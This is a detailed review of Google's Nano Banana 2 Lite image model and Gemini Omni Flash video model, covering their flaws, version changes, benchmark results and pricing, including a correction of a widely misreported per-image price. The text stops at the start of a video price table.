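The near-perfect text score may not hold for crowded scenes. On release day the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked Lite for a scene in the style of *Where's Waldo?*, with a raccoon holding a ham radio. The picture showed a woodland festival with one banner reading "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and another reading "FOREST FIVAL", though signs such as "BANDSTAND" were spelled correctly. This is only one picture, but a busy scene with a dozen signs gives the model many more chances to make mistakes than a greeting card or a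 poster headline, which were among IMG.LY's text prompts and need only a few words.

Kittl, a design platform, also praised Lite's legible text and character consistency but found it weaker at editing than Nano Banana 2 and Pro.

Academic tests of related models give some indirect evidence about Lite. *GenOlympiad* (2026) uses very hard prompts, including ones that require the model to work something out before drawing or to follow the laws of physics. On the stricter of its two scores, Nano Banana Pro got 23.9, Nano Banana 2 got 12.4, GPT Image 2 got 10.2 and the original Nano Banana got 5.5. But voters on Artificial Analysis slightly prefer Nano Banana 2's pictures to Pro's, and prefer GPT Image 2's to both. Lite's win over Pro in Google's text-to-image ratings therefore doesn't show that Lite could match Pro on a difficult diagram.

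*GenOlympiad* also tested having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before they reached the image model. This raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. A smaller rewriting model brought almost no improvement. A developer who wants complicated pictures from Lite could try the same method, though it might not produce the same gain.

*MoI-Bench* (2026), by contrast, is too easy for the best models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded pictures and edits on eight criteria, each with a maximum score of 1. Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro all scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on all eight criteria. Human voters see larger differences between these models than the scores show.

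### Known flaws and the work they would spoil

Google lists the same six flaws in Lite's card as it does for Nano Banana 2, so the ratings are a better guide to how the two models differ.

The first flaw is that small text, long paragraphs and full pages of text are often blurry at 1K. The furniture shop could reasonably ask Lite for a sale poster with three large words, but not for a page of assembly instructions. A line of 80 letters across a 1,024-pixel picture leaves less than 13 pixels for each letter, even with no margins. Google suggests using Lite for "intricate diagrams", which seems optimistic for diagrams with many labels. It is safer to have Lite make the picture and then add the small text in design software.

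Characters also don't always look the same in Lite's output as in the picture the user supplies. A slightly different face may not matter in a single advertisement, but it would spoil a children's book or a comic, where the same character appears on every page. It matters most when the character is a real person, because friends and family will notice a small change. Google DeepMind adds that the model can get small faces wrong, so wedding groups and crowd scenes need a close look.

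Confusion between left and right is harder to catch than the wrong face on an armchair cushion, because a diagram with a lever on the wrong side can look perfect. Lite is a poor choice for assembly diagrams, seating plans or anatomy drawings unless somebody who knows the subject checks each one. School worksheets and maps need the same check, because Lite also has what Google describes as limited world knowledge, 3D reasoning and factuality, and could add convincing but false details.

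The other two flaws affect editing. If a user circles a lamp in red and asks Lite to remove the lamp, Lite may follow only part of the instruction or leave some of the red ink in the finished picture. Occasionally it also copies part of the user's picture unchanged into the new one. The furniture shop could get an armchair that still has its studio lighting in a room full of evening sun. Google DeepMind warns that major lighting changes, such as turning day into night, and blending several images can produce unnatural results. An estate agent who wants to turn a daytime photograph of a house into an evening one would be better off starting with Nano Banana 2.1.

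## How Gemini Omni Flash makes and edits video

If the furniture shop now wants its armchair in a short film, it can give Gemini Omni Flash a written description, photographs or a clip it has already shot, and Omni returns a video with sound. In the June preview, clips ran from three to ten seconds at 720p, according to Google's changelog. A widescreen 720p frame measures 1,280 by 720 pixels, slightly fewer in total than a 1K image from Nano Banana 2 Lite. At 24 frames a second, a ten-second clip has 240 frames.

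### Starting from text or pictures

If the shop sends only text, Omni generates everything the prompt leaves open, including the sound. In its guide to version 1.1, Google warns that the model makes several shots by default and tries to build a small story out of them. To get one slow pan across the room, the shop has to ask for "a single continuous shot", and to prevent speech it has to add "No dialogue". The prompt can also set the timing, as in "After 3 seconds, a woman enters the scene." Google has evaluated the model only in English.

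A photograph can serve as the first frame of a clip, with the prompt describing what happens next. Only that frame is certain to match the photograph. If the photograph shows an armchair from the front and the camera circles it, Omni has to invent the back, which could be a problem for a shop that sells the real chair.

Photographs can also serve as references, which show Omni what something looks like without becoming frames of the video. In Google's example, Omni uses a picture of a cat and a picture of yarn to make a clip of the cat batting at a ball of yarn. The cat's appearance comes from its picture, and the setting and action come from the prompt. A reference can also supply a visual style. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* gives a limit of ten images per prompt.

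The prompt usually determines which of these roles a picture plays. Google's example pairs a drawing of a fish jumping out of water with a prompt for realistic footage that follows the drawing's movement but never shows the drawing. Developers can also mark each picture's role with a tag, or name the mode in a separate setting. Google recommends trying the prompt first, because the setting adds constraints.

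### Editing an existing clip

To edit a video, the developer supplies a clip and an instruction, and Omni returns a new version. It should keep whatever the instruction doesn't mention, such as the people, their movements and the camera angle. The original clip can be one Omni made earlier or, in most countries, the developer's own footage. Google limited uploaded clips to ten seconds in version 1.1.

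Long descriptions help when making a video, but in an edit they may cause unwanted changes. One of Google's examples of a bad instruction describes a small black cat running in from the right, jumping onto a man's lap and being stroked while he looks down. Google's improved version is "Add a cat that jumps onto his lap, he begins to pet it", followed by a request to keep everything else the same.

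The advertising group WPP told Google Cloud that its teams had tried using Omni to swap products, adapt adverts for different markets and change a clip's visual style. Omni can't edit voices, though, because Google has held that ability back for safety reasons.

### Session history and accumulating errors

Developers can revise Omni's clips through the Interactions API, as they can Lite's pictures. In Google's example, the first request is for a clip of a woman playing the violin outdoors. The second contains only the instruction "Make the violin invisible" and the first result's identifier, which lets Omni work from the earlier clip.

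When Omni generates a new video from a prompt alone, it has no existing clip to work from. A developer could write a new prompt about a woman miming the violin, but would probably get a different woman in a different park.

A program can ask Google not to store a result, which Google suggests as part of a faster setup, but the program then can't use the result's identifier to edit it in a later turn. Developers who use Omni through another company may also need to check that sessions work there. Vercel, which offers the model through its AI Gateway, tells customers to check which settings the gateway passes on.

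Even with the history, Omni generates a whole new video each turn, so it may change details outside the part the developer wanted to edit. The next edit then starts from the altered clip. For example, if the second edit blurs the pattern on a cushion, the third may keep the blur as part of the scene.

Small risks add up quickly. Suppose each edit has a 95% chance of leaving the cushion intact, and the edits are independent. The chance that it survives n edits is then

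P(intact after n edits) = 0.95ⁿ

That is 77% after five edits and 60% after ten. The 95% is an illustration, since Google publishes no such rate. The real figure must depend on the clip and the edit, and the stored history might help Omni recover a lost detail. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists complete consistency through edits as an unsolved problem, along with complex motion and perfectly accurate text.

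If the fourth edit spoils something, developers can limit the damage by sending a different instruction with the identifier of the third edit. Combining several changes in one instruction also reduces the number of passes through the model, but a long instruction again risks unwanted changes. Two or three short requests per turn may be a reasonable compromise.

### What Google has disclosed about Omni's design

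Google DeepMind describes Omni as a transformer that natively accepts text, images, video and audio. The company trained the model on all four using TPUs. The audio and video had written captions at several levels of detail, which presumably helps the model follow both brief and elaborate prompts. The company also filtered the training videos for quality, safety and legal compliance, and removed videos whose content was too similar to one another.

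It doesn't give the model's size, the amount of training data or where the videos came from. It says Omni combines "Gemini's intelligence" with Google's generative media models, but doesn't name the models or explain how they fit together.

The word "transformer" doesn't indicate how Omni produces a frame either, because both token prediction and diffusion can use a transformer. Google also hasn't explained how Omni keeps sound and picture in sync, or which parts of the session history it uses when editing.

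### What the API left out at launch

The June API didn't accept audio references, although Google DeepMind's model card lists audio files among Omni's inputs, so the shop could only describe a voice in the prompt. The launch publicity could easily mislead people about this, because WPP, which had early access, praised Omni's use of "image, audio, and video input references".

The preview also couldn't extend a scene. A developer who wanted 20 seconds of video had to make two clips and join them, and the armchair or the light might not match.

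Reference videos are short clips that show Omni what a person or object looks like, rather than footage for it to edit. The API accepted them but didn't process them correctly, so a developer could send one, get a video back and not realise that the reference hadn't worked.

### Version 1.1: longer scenes and more control

Google addressed two of these gaps on 27 August. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced scene extension, working video references, control over the first and last frames, and new resolutions.

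To extend a scene, Omni uses up to ten seconds of the existing clip to generate three to ten seconds more. Google says its previous models used only the final second. If an actor turns away from the camera two seconds before the end, for example, a model given only the last second has no face to match when the actor turns back.

Three extensions can lengthen a ten-second clip to 40 seconds. For the third, Omni uses only seconds 20 to 30, which don't show an armchair that was last on screen at second 15. Google recommends adding reference pictures or clips when extending a scene, which would help here.

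When Omni extends a clip, it can add footage only at the end, and it alters some of the original's final frames to hide the join. Anyone extending approved footage should therefore check those frames again. Omni can add more dialogue to clips it generated, but not to uploaded clips in which someone is already talking.

With first- and last-frame control, the developer supplies two pictures and Omni makes the footage between them. The shop could use photographs of the armchair from the front and the side, so that the camera movement starts and ends on the real product. Using the same picture for both frames makes a loop.

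Version 1.1 can also make drafts at 360p, which has a quarter of the pixels of 720p, for about a third of the price. Google says this is up to 60% faster, but that figure is for the throughput of the whole system, so a single draft may not speed up as much.

1.1 also offers 1080p and 4K. Omni produces these by upscaling, which means enlarging a smaller video and estimating the missing pixels. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so upscaling should give cleaner edges on a large screen but can't recover the real weave of the armchair's fabric.

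Google's instructions for video references conflict with its demonstration. In the August announcement, a prompt uses three videos of dancers to make a dog, an octopus and a bear perform the three dances together. The developer guide allows three reference clips of up to three seconds each, but it rules out "referencing or reasoning across multiple videos" and warns of worse results. Google may mean that each clip can guide one character but that Omni can't compare or combine footage. The guide also says that Omni ignores the clips' sound and that these references work best for likenesses, so a developer who needs to copy a particular movement should test it before promising it to a client.

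### Version 1.2: fifteen seconds in one pass

On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced "native" 15-second generation and editing, meaning that Omni makes the whole clip at once instead of extending a shorter one. Developers can choose any whole number of seconds from 3 to 15. According to Google Cloud, extensions and clips with specified first and last frames are still limited to 10 seconds.

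Google also says that 1.2 keeps people and objects more consistent and produces more natural speech. The June preview already had turn-by-turn editing, though *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) presents it as another step forward. Google Cloud instead lists as new the option to add up to two reference images when editing or extending a video. The shop could film a room once, then send Omni a photograph of each new armchair to add to the video.

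The most useful change for drafting may be separate upscaling. In 1.1, developers set the resolution before Omni made a video. In 1.2, they can make several drafts at 360p, pick one and enlarge it to 720p or 1080p. They can also enlarge a 720p video to 1080p or 4K. To reproduce a result, developers can set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generation.

TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a directory entry based on Google's documentation, lists a maximum of 30 seconds for an extended video, down from 40 in version 1.1. If that is right, a program written to make 40-second videos could fail at its last extension after switching to version 1.2.

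The published token limits for 1.2 are also puzzling. TrustList gives 5,792 output tokens for each second of 720p video and an output limit of 65,536 tokens. At that rate, 15 seconds would need

15 × 5,792 = 86,880 tokens

which is well over the limit. The limit would allow only about 11 seconds. The same rate fits the June preview perfectly, since Google Cloud gave its output limit as 57,920 tokens, exactly ten seconds' worth. TrustList's limit may be wrong, or Google may apply it differently to long videos. Several Google sources confirm the 15 seconds, so developers can rely on that figure more than on the token limit.

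### Which limits remained in December 2026

| | June preview | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one clip | 3–10 seconds | 3–10 seconds | 3–15 seconds |
| Longest extended video | No extension | 40 seconds | 30 seconds, according to TrustList |
| Resolution | 720p | 360p or 720p; 1080p and 4K by upscaling | Same, and can upscale a finished clip |
| First and last frames | No | Yes | Yes, up to 10 seconds |
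| Audio as input | No | No | No |
| Video references | Accepted but not processed correctly | Up to three, of 3 seconds each | No change announced |
| Status on the Gemini API | Preview, since shut down | Stable, now replaced by 1.2 | Stable |
| Status on Google Cloud | Preview | Preview at release | Stable |

Of the three gaps at launch, only the lack of audio references clearly remains. Google Cloud lists text, images and video as the inputs for 1.2, so developers still can't give Omni a voice or piece of music to follow, seven months after Google DeepMind named audio as an input.

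The original 720p ceiling also survives in a sense, because Omni still reaches 1080p and 4K only by upscaling.

Some restrictions in Google's guide to 1.1 probably still apply too, since Google Cloud's notice for 1.2 doesn't mention lifting them. For instance, Omni can't use YouTube videos as source material, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't edit or extend footage they upload, though they can revise clips that Omni made.

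For a while, which version was stable depended on where a developer used it. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* lists 1.1 as stable and the June preview as shut down in the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* shows that business customers first received 1.1 as a preview. Google Cloud had also planned to retire the June preview on 30 June 2027, nine months after its planned shutdown in the Gemini API.

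Version 1.2 launched as a stable product on both services and added the reserved capacity that Google Cloud customers had been waiting for since June.

### Choosing between Omni and Veo 3.1

Google still offers developers a separate video model, Veo 3.1. It scheduled the older Veo 2 and Veo 3.0 to shut down on 30 June, the day Omni's API opened, and told developers using them to move to Veo 3.1.

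At that point, Veo 3.1 was the safer choice for finished video. Google had added 4K output to Veo in January and offered 3.1 as a stable model on Google Cloud, while Omni was still a 720p preview. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to video models, recommended Veo 3.1 for reliable text-to-video work, even though Omni had reportedly replaced Veo in Flow and the Gemini app. Omni's advantage was editing, since Veo 3.1 can't refine a video through a series of plain-English instructions, as Build Fast with AI pointed out.

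Most of Veo's advantages were gone by December. Omni 1.2 is stable and offers 4K, though only by upscaling. Omni may now be the more settled of the two on the Gemini API, because Google listed Veo 3.1 there only as a preview in June and its changelog shows no stable release up to mid-October. Google Cloud was still adding Veo features on 11 November, so it doesn't appear about to withdraw the model.

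A developer whose program already makes good clips with Veo 3.1 in a single pass has little reason to switch it to Omni. Omni is the better choice when someone will want to edit the clip after it is made, or when the job starts with existing footage. For a new project that needs neither, it makes sense to run the same prompts through both models and compare the results.

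## How good the videos are

People who compare short clips side by side rank Gemini Omni Flash at or near the top, but it is much less reliable at depicting facts. In the most detailed independent test, almost all of its clips looked good, but fewer than half were scientifically accurate.

### Google's own comparisons

Google DeepMind included no test results in its May model card for Omni. It promised to publish them on the day developers got access, covering five abilities: making video from text, from a picture, and from references; editing video; and making still images.

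*Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* reports results for three of the five. Google had people compare Omni's clips with those of rival models for overall preference and for how well each clip followed the instructions. Omni came first in editing video (504 examples) and in making video from text (the 1,003 prompts of Meta's public MovieGenBench). It tied for first with Grok Imagine Video and Kling in animating pictures (355 picture-and-prompt pairs from VBench, another public benchmark).

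The article gives no winning margins and names Omni's rivals only in the comparison that ended in a tie. These omissions matter most for editing, because public voters in June preferred the edits of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to Omni's. Google's editing result would contradict that vote only if Google included Seedance in its comparison.

A tie on 355 pairs also leaves room for a real difference. If each pair produced one vote and two models were equally good, the 95% margin of error would be

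1.96 × √(0.25 / 355) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points either way. One of the three models could therefore be slightly better than the others without the test detecting it. With 1,003 prompts the margin shrinks to about three points.

These results are for the first version of Omni. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google has since updated that version's card and issued a separate one for version 1.2, dated 5 November.

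### What public voters preferred in June

Arena ranks video models separately for each task. Agentpedia (2026), a website for developers, copied Arena's June tables, including the margins of error and vote counts. The fifth column here gives Omni's expected share of votes against Seedance 2.0.

| Task | Date | Omni | Seedance 2.0 | Omni's expected share | Votes involving Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
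| Video from text | 10 June | 1,527 ± 14 | 1,466 ± 8 | 59% | 2,649 |
| Video from a picture | 23 June | 1,469 ± 11 | 1,474 ± 10 | 49% | 5,373 |
| Editing | 29 June | 1,347 ± 16 | 1,377 ± 12 | 46% | 998 |

Omni had a clear lead in text-to-video. Even if its true score were at the bottom of its range and Seedance's at the top, Omni would still be 39 points ahead. Omni also scored well above Google's best Veo 3.1 entry, which had 1,369 points. Voters would choose Omni's clip over Veo's about 71% of the time.

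Arena marked all three of Omni's scores as preliminary because they were based on few votes. Such scores can change, but Seedance's early score changed little. Its text-to-video score was a preliminary 1,460 when *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* appeared, and 1,466 in June after more than 34,000 votes.

In animating pictures, Omni and Seedance were effectively tied. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was level with them too, at 1,466 points.

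Seedance narrowly beat Omni in editing, the task Google promotes most. Arena said in its launch-day post that Omni was nearly 40 points above the next-best model, which was true of its lead over Alibaba's HappyHorse, in third place. The editing board ranked only seven models, so second place there is less impressive than second place among the 42 on the picture board. Still, Omni was 153 points ahead of Runway's Gen-4 Aleph, a tool aimed at professional editors. A lead of that size means Omni would win about 71% of comparisons between the two.

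### Rankings in late 2026

The June scores are for the preview version of Omni. Version 1.2 did at least as well on its debut. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison of video models from mid-November, reports that 1.2 reached the top of two Arena boards on 5 November, but doesn't name the boards or give the scores.

Omni's rivals had meanwhile slipped in the rankings. In early September, Alibaba's new Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video board in the top three, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings. By the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 listed it eighth, behind Seedance 2.0 in sixth and the newer Seedance 2.5 in seventh.

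A newer version doesn't always rank higher than the one it replaces, although models ranked next to each other may be tied within the margins of error. Developers who were happy with Omni 1.1 have reason to test their own prompts on 1.2.

### K-Dense's test of scientific accuracy

K-Dense's *Benchmarking Google's Omni Flash for Scientific Video* tested whether a teacher or researcher could use Omni's clips without an expert checking them. K-Dense, which had early access to the model through the API, wrote 35 prompts covering nine areas, including video from text, on-screen labels, animated pictures, reference images and editing over several turns. It ran each prompt once. This produced 34 silent clips; the remaining prompt deliberately requested 1080p, which the API rejected.

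K-Dense judged the clips in three rounds. After a first look, a panel of AI reviewers checked still frames against lists of facts and tried to find errors. One person then watched the full videos. Each later round turned up mistakes that the previous one had missed.

In the end, 16 of the 34 clips scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy, four scored 3, and 14 had serious errors. These examples give an idea of the range:

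| Clip | Accuracy | What K-Dense found |
|---|---|---|
| Water cycle on a whiteboard | 5 | Every label spelled correctly, and the cycle complete |
| Methane burning | 5 | Correct molecules, with no atoms gained or lost |
| Black hole | 5 | Light from the disk bends around the hole as it should |
| Beating heart | 2 | Oxygen-rich blood appears on both sides, not just the left |
| Cell making a protein | 2 | Genetic code read in groups of four bases instead of three |
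| Container ship dropped into the sea | 2 | Too little water displaced, and the containers don't fall off |
| Cell division | 1 | Chromosome copies still joined as they move apart |

The ship is a particularly useful example because Google DeepMind says Omni has an "intuitive understanding" of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids. In one of its own demonstrations, Google DeepMind asks Omni for an "accurate" clay animation of a protein folding. K-Dense also asked for a folding protein, in a different style. Its reviewer, judging as a biochemist, found that the chain simply morphed from one shape into another.

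Two of the 14 failures seem harshly judged. K-Dense asked for a three-tonne car to paraglide safely off a cliff, then marked the clip down as physically impossible. It also asked Omni to replace a teacher with a robot and keep the diagram in the background, which Omni did, but the diagram was already wrong. Without these two clips, 12 of 32, or more than a third, still have serious errors.

The test has other limits. K-Dense chose many of the prompts to expose weaknesses, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary advertising clips. It made only one attempt at each prompt, while most users would try again after a bad result. The human reviewer admitted not being an expert in some of the subjects, such as black holes.

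K-Dense also measured speed, which Google hadn't disclosed at launch. A clip took about 39 seconds on average, and the four edits of eight-second clips took about 57 seconds each.

### Text and edits in the same test

Omni handled a few large words much better than many small ones. In a clip of a scientist at a blackboard, "E=mc²" was perfect, but the equations and notes around it were gibberish. A volcano had correct labels for "Magma Chamber" and "Conduit", but also nonsense labels such as "Mora Claw". In a video lesson on the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells release energy, one label switched between "ATP" and "Citric Acid".

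Google's own demonstrations of text mostly show only a little text at a time, which is easier. One shows a sentence one word at a time, and another shows one letter of the alphabet at a time.

Starting from a finished picture helped a lot. K-Dense made a labelled diagram of a nerve cell with Nano Banana 2, then had Omni animate a pulse travelling along it. All nine labels stayed sharp. The labels on a cross-section of the Earth also stayed intact. But starting from a picture didn't prevent biological errors. When K-Dense had Omni animate a picture of a dividing cell, the number of chromosomes changed from frame to frame.

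Omni keeps a scene consistent across edits, but this can also preserve mistakes. K-Dense began with a rotating DNA helix and asked for its two strands to separate into a fork, but they barely moved apart. Omni then redrew the scene as a chalkboard sketch and as a blueprint, keeping the shape and motion very well. However, the first helix appeared to twist to the left, whereas ordinary DNA twists to the right, and every later version had the same mistake. The first clip is therefore worth checking carefully before editing it.

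### Why a popular clip can be wrong

Arena's voters choose the clip they prefer, and most of them can't tell whether a scientific detail, such as the shape of a chromosome, is correct. K-Dense gave Omni 5 out of 5 for visual quality and 5 out of 5 for following the requested style and composition, which voters can easily see. It gave the model 1 out of 5 for readiness to make scientific videos unsupervised, and the wrong clips looked as professional as the correct ones.

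A simple calculation shows how little such errors might affect a ranking. Suppose people prefer the look of one model's clips 60% of the time, but 41% of those clips contain a serious error, the same rate as in K-Dense's test. Its rival makes no errors. If voters notice one error in ten, and always choose the rival when they do, the first model's share of the votes is

0.60 × (1 − 0.41 × 0.10) ≈ 0.58

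It still wins comfortably. If the voters were experts who noticed every error, its share would be

0.60 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.35

and it would lose badly with exactly the same clips. The numbers are only an illustration, but they explain how Omni could lead a public ranking and fail more than a third of a science test.

The voters' judgement is probably more useful to the furniture shop when it wants an attractive advert. A video that shows customers how to assemble the chair would need an accuracy check, because a screw going into the wrong hole could look convincing.

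### Speech, faces and movement

K-Dense's clips had no sound, so the evidence on speech comes from invideo's *Gemini Omni Flash review*, which describes more than 30 outputs from the first version. When one person was talking, the lips matched the words for six or seven seconds and then often began to drift, though some ten-second clips stayed in sync throughout. With two people talking, Omni sometimes gave one person's lines to the other.

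The same review found that complicated interactions between objects worked about half the time. Stop-motion animation sometimes dropped to a choppy 8 to 12 frames a second. But captions followed moving people accurately, and when invideo moved two characters from a room to the surface of the moon, the light on them changed to match.

invideo sells AI video tools, and its review doesn't give a count of successes and failures for each task. It also credits Omni with "native 4K output" in one place and says in another that 4K comes from upscaling. Its praise for Omni's "scientifically accurate" explainers deserves particular caution. K-Dense's first look was also too generous, and invideo doesn't describe any check by a specialist.

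*Google Omni Review*, by the AI filmmaking school Curious Refuge, found the footage over-sharpened and artificial, with diagonal bands and unstable textures. Explosions and other effects looked pasted onto the scene. Curious Refuge considered Seedance 2.0 well ahead for professional work. Several of its tests changed or added to existing material, such as turning asteroids into meatballs, so its verdict seems more consistent with Omni's position on Arena's video-editing leaderboard than with its first place in text-to-video.

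Action scenes were another weak point. Agentpedia describes two comparisons by a creator called Alpha Mom, who ranked Omni second to Seedance both times. For a bridge-jumping stunt, Omni needed seven attempts to produce a usable clip, compared with four for Seedance. That is one person's experience with one scene, but invideo also found that Omni softened fast or violent contact between people.

Another creator, JSFILMZ, found that people stopped looking like themselves when Omni changed a video's style. Machine Heart's *Is Google I/O’s Biggest Winner Not Google?* reports that early users complained about inconsistent faces and poor detail in long shots. DoNews lists changing faces, unconvincing movement and garbled shop signs as common complaints about video models in general.

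All of these hands-on findings concern the first version. Oberoi reports that version 1.2 should follow reference images more closely, in addition to the promised gains in speech and consistency. The findings on lip sync and faces are therefore the most likely to be out of date. They are also worth retesting first, because if the lips still drifted after seven seconds, more than half of a 15-second speech would be out of sync.

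## What the images and video cost

A picture from Nano Banana 2 Lite costs a little over three cents. A ten-second clip from Gemini Omni Flash cost about a dollar when developers first got access in June 2026, and costs about 70 cents with the latest version. Google offers no free tier for either model on the Gemini API.

### How the image price works

On its August 2026 price list, Google charges $30 per million tokens for the images Lite produces. Each 1K image uses 1,120 tokens, so one image costs

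1,120 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.0336

Batch processing lowers the rate to $15 per million tokens, or 1.68 cents an image, for developers who can wait up to 24 hours.

Google charges separately for input, at $0.25 per million tokens, and for any text the model writes, including its thinking, at $1.50 per million. These charges are small. A 200-word prompt from the furniture shop costs less than a hundredth of a cent. According to Google Cloud, an input photograph uses 1,120 tokens, which cost about 0.03 cents. Attaching the maximum of 14 photographs raises the cost of a picture from 3.36 cents to 3.75. A thousand tokens of thinking would add 0.15 cents.

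Pictures cost slightly more in long editing sessions if the program resends the earlier pictures with each edit. The tenth edit would send ten pictures, adding about 0.3 cents. Google Cloud lists a lower price for cached input, but according to Google's developer documentation, Lite doesn't support caching. This conflict has little effect on the price, because the discount would save at most about a third of a cent per picture.

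Failed pictures can matter much more. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that return an error, but it charges the full price for a picture with a misspelled sign. A more useful figure for planning is therefore

cost per usable picture = price per picture ÷ share of pictures that are usable

If the shop can use only half of Lite's pictures, each usable one costs 6.7 cents, before counting the time somebody spends checking them.

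### The "per 1,000 images" error

Several outlets misread "$0.034 per 1K image", the price in Google's launch post, as the price of a thousand images. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite* (2026), which APH Networks reposted, contained the mistake, as did TweakTown's *Google expands its AI image generation lineup with Nano Banana 2 Lite*. Clubic's *Nano Banana 2 Lite bat tous les records de vitesse* (2026) attributed the misread price to Google, and The Next Web's *Google releases Nano Banana 2 Lite* reported "under four cents per thousand images".

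A thousand images actually cost $33.60. A company that trusted these reports might budget $3.40 for 100,000 images and receive a bill for $3,360.

The token price shows the outlets' mistake. At $30 per million tokens, 3.4 cents buys about 1,133 tokens, enough for one picture. The outlets would be right only if Lite made each picture with about one token.

The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* correctly gave the price as $0.034 "per image at 1K resolution", next to the prices of Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* also made clear that "1K" was the resolution.

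No correction seems to have followed. Clubic's and eWeek's pages show no edits after publication on 1 July, and The Next Web's article carried no correction notice that month. Google Cloud uses the same confusing wording for the original Nano Banana, which it lists at "$0.039 per 1K output image". The Gemini API price list states Lite's price more clearly, as "$0.0336 per 1K resolution image".

### Lite compared with the other Nano Banana models

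These are the prices from Google's August list:

| Model | Tokens per 1K image | Price per million tokens | One image | A thousand images | One image in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 1,120 | $30 | $0.034 | $33.60 | $0.017 |
| Original Nano Banana | 1,290 | $30 | $0.039 | $38.70 | $0.020 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,120 | $60 | $0.067 | $67.20 | $0.034 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,120 | $120 | $0.134 | $134.40 | $0.067 |

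Google promised "lower costs" to developers who moved from the original Nano Banana to Lite. The saving is modest, at about half a cent per image, or 13%. Google charges the same rate per token for both models, so the saving comes entirely from Lite using 170 fewer tokens per image.

It would save more by keeping the original and using batch processing, which cuts the bill by half. Doing both would save 57%.

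Nano Banana 2 costs twice as much as Lite for immediate results. In batch, it costs $0.0336 per image, the same as Lite's standard price. Over the summer, a developer who would otherwise have paid Lite's standard rate could therefore get the higher-rated model for the same money by waiting a day. Lite was still half the price when both models ran in batch.

Nano Banana 2 cost twice as much per picture as Lite, so it was cheaper per usable picture only if its share of usable pictures was more than twice Lite's. That was impossible if more than half of Lite's pictures were usable. Lite was probably the better buy for simple product shots, but Nano Banana 2 could well have cost less for difficult edits, where Lite was weaker.

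Google charges $0.134 for a Pro image at either 1K or 2K, so a 2K image from Pro costs no more per pixel than an image from Lite. A Nano Banana 2 image costs $0.101 at 2K and $0.151 at 4K. The 4K image costs four and a half times as much as one from Lite but has sixteen times as many pixels, which makes it better value for a printed poster.

### How Nano Banana 2.1 changed the comparison

Nano Banana 2.1 made the batch trick largely pointless in October. On the model's release day, Blanco (2026) reported in *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google* that it costs $0.0336 per 1K image, half the price of Nano Banana 2. Developers can now get the newer, higher-ranked model for the same price as Lite, without waiting.

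The two models' other prices still differ. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 2.1 at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million text output tokens. These are six and five times Lite's rates, respectively.

For a picture made from a short prompt, the difference is negligible. It grows with reference photographs and thinking. Suppose that 2.1 uses 1,120 tokens for each input photograph, as Nano Banana 2 does. The totals per picture would then be:

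| Request | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Nano Banana 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short text prompt only | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |
| One photograph and 500 tokens of thinking | 3.5 cents | 3.9 cents |
| 14 photographs, no thinking | 3.8 cents | 5.7 cents |

Price alone is therefore no longer a good reason to choose Lite for most work. Its remaining advantage is mainly speed.

### Cheaper image models

When Lite was released, Google accurately called it the most cost-efficient model "in the Nano Banana family", but Imagen 4 Fast, from an older family of image models, cost less, at $0.02 per image. Google had already scheduled all three Imagen 4 models to shut down on 17 August, seven weeks after Lite's release, according to its changelog.

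A developer who moved from Imagen 4 Fast to Lite would pay 68% more per picture at the standard rate. At the batch rate, Lite costs slightly less than Imagen 4 Fast did.

Other companies also undercut Google, including Meta with Muse Image and Microsoft with MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. AnotherWrapper's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) Pricing* names Seedream 5.0 Lite, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Qwen Image 3.0 Pro as the first models to consider as cheaper alternatives to the original Nano Banana. The original costs only half a cent more than Lite, so these models are also worth comparing with Lite for large jobs.

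### How the video price works

Google counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. For the June version of Omni it charged $17.50 per million of these tokens, so one second cost

5,792 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.101

A ten-second clip cost about $1.01, the same as 30 pictures from Lite. At 24 frames a second, though, each frame used about 241 tokens and cost 0.4 cents, an eighth of the price of a Lite picture with a similar number of pixels.

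Input to Omni costs $1.50 per million tokens, and text output costs $9 per million. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) gives the token counts for input to version 1.1. A reference photograph uses 1,120 tokens and costs less than a fifth of a cent. Uploaded video uses 5,792 tokens a second, the same rate as the video Omni produces, so a ten-second clip adds about nine cents.

Omni makes the whole clip again for each edit, so even a small fix to an uploaded ten-second clip cost about $1.10 at the June rate, slightly more than making a new one from text.

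Omni also has no batch discount, so customers who can wait overnight can halve the cost of their images but not of their videos. Adi notes that version 1.1 doesn't support batch processing, and Google Cloud lists only pay-as-you-go and reserved capacity for version 1.2.

### Cheaper drafts and a price cut

Version 1.1 kept the June price for 720p in August and added other resolutions. Version 1.2 lowered all the video prices in November. The table shows the price per second for both, with Google's August prices for Veo 3.1:

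| Resolution | Omni tokens per second | Omni 1.1 | Omni 1.2 | Veo 3.1 Lite | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
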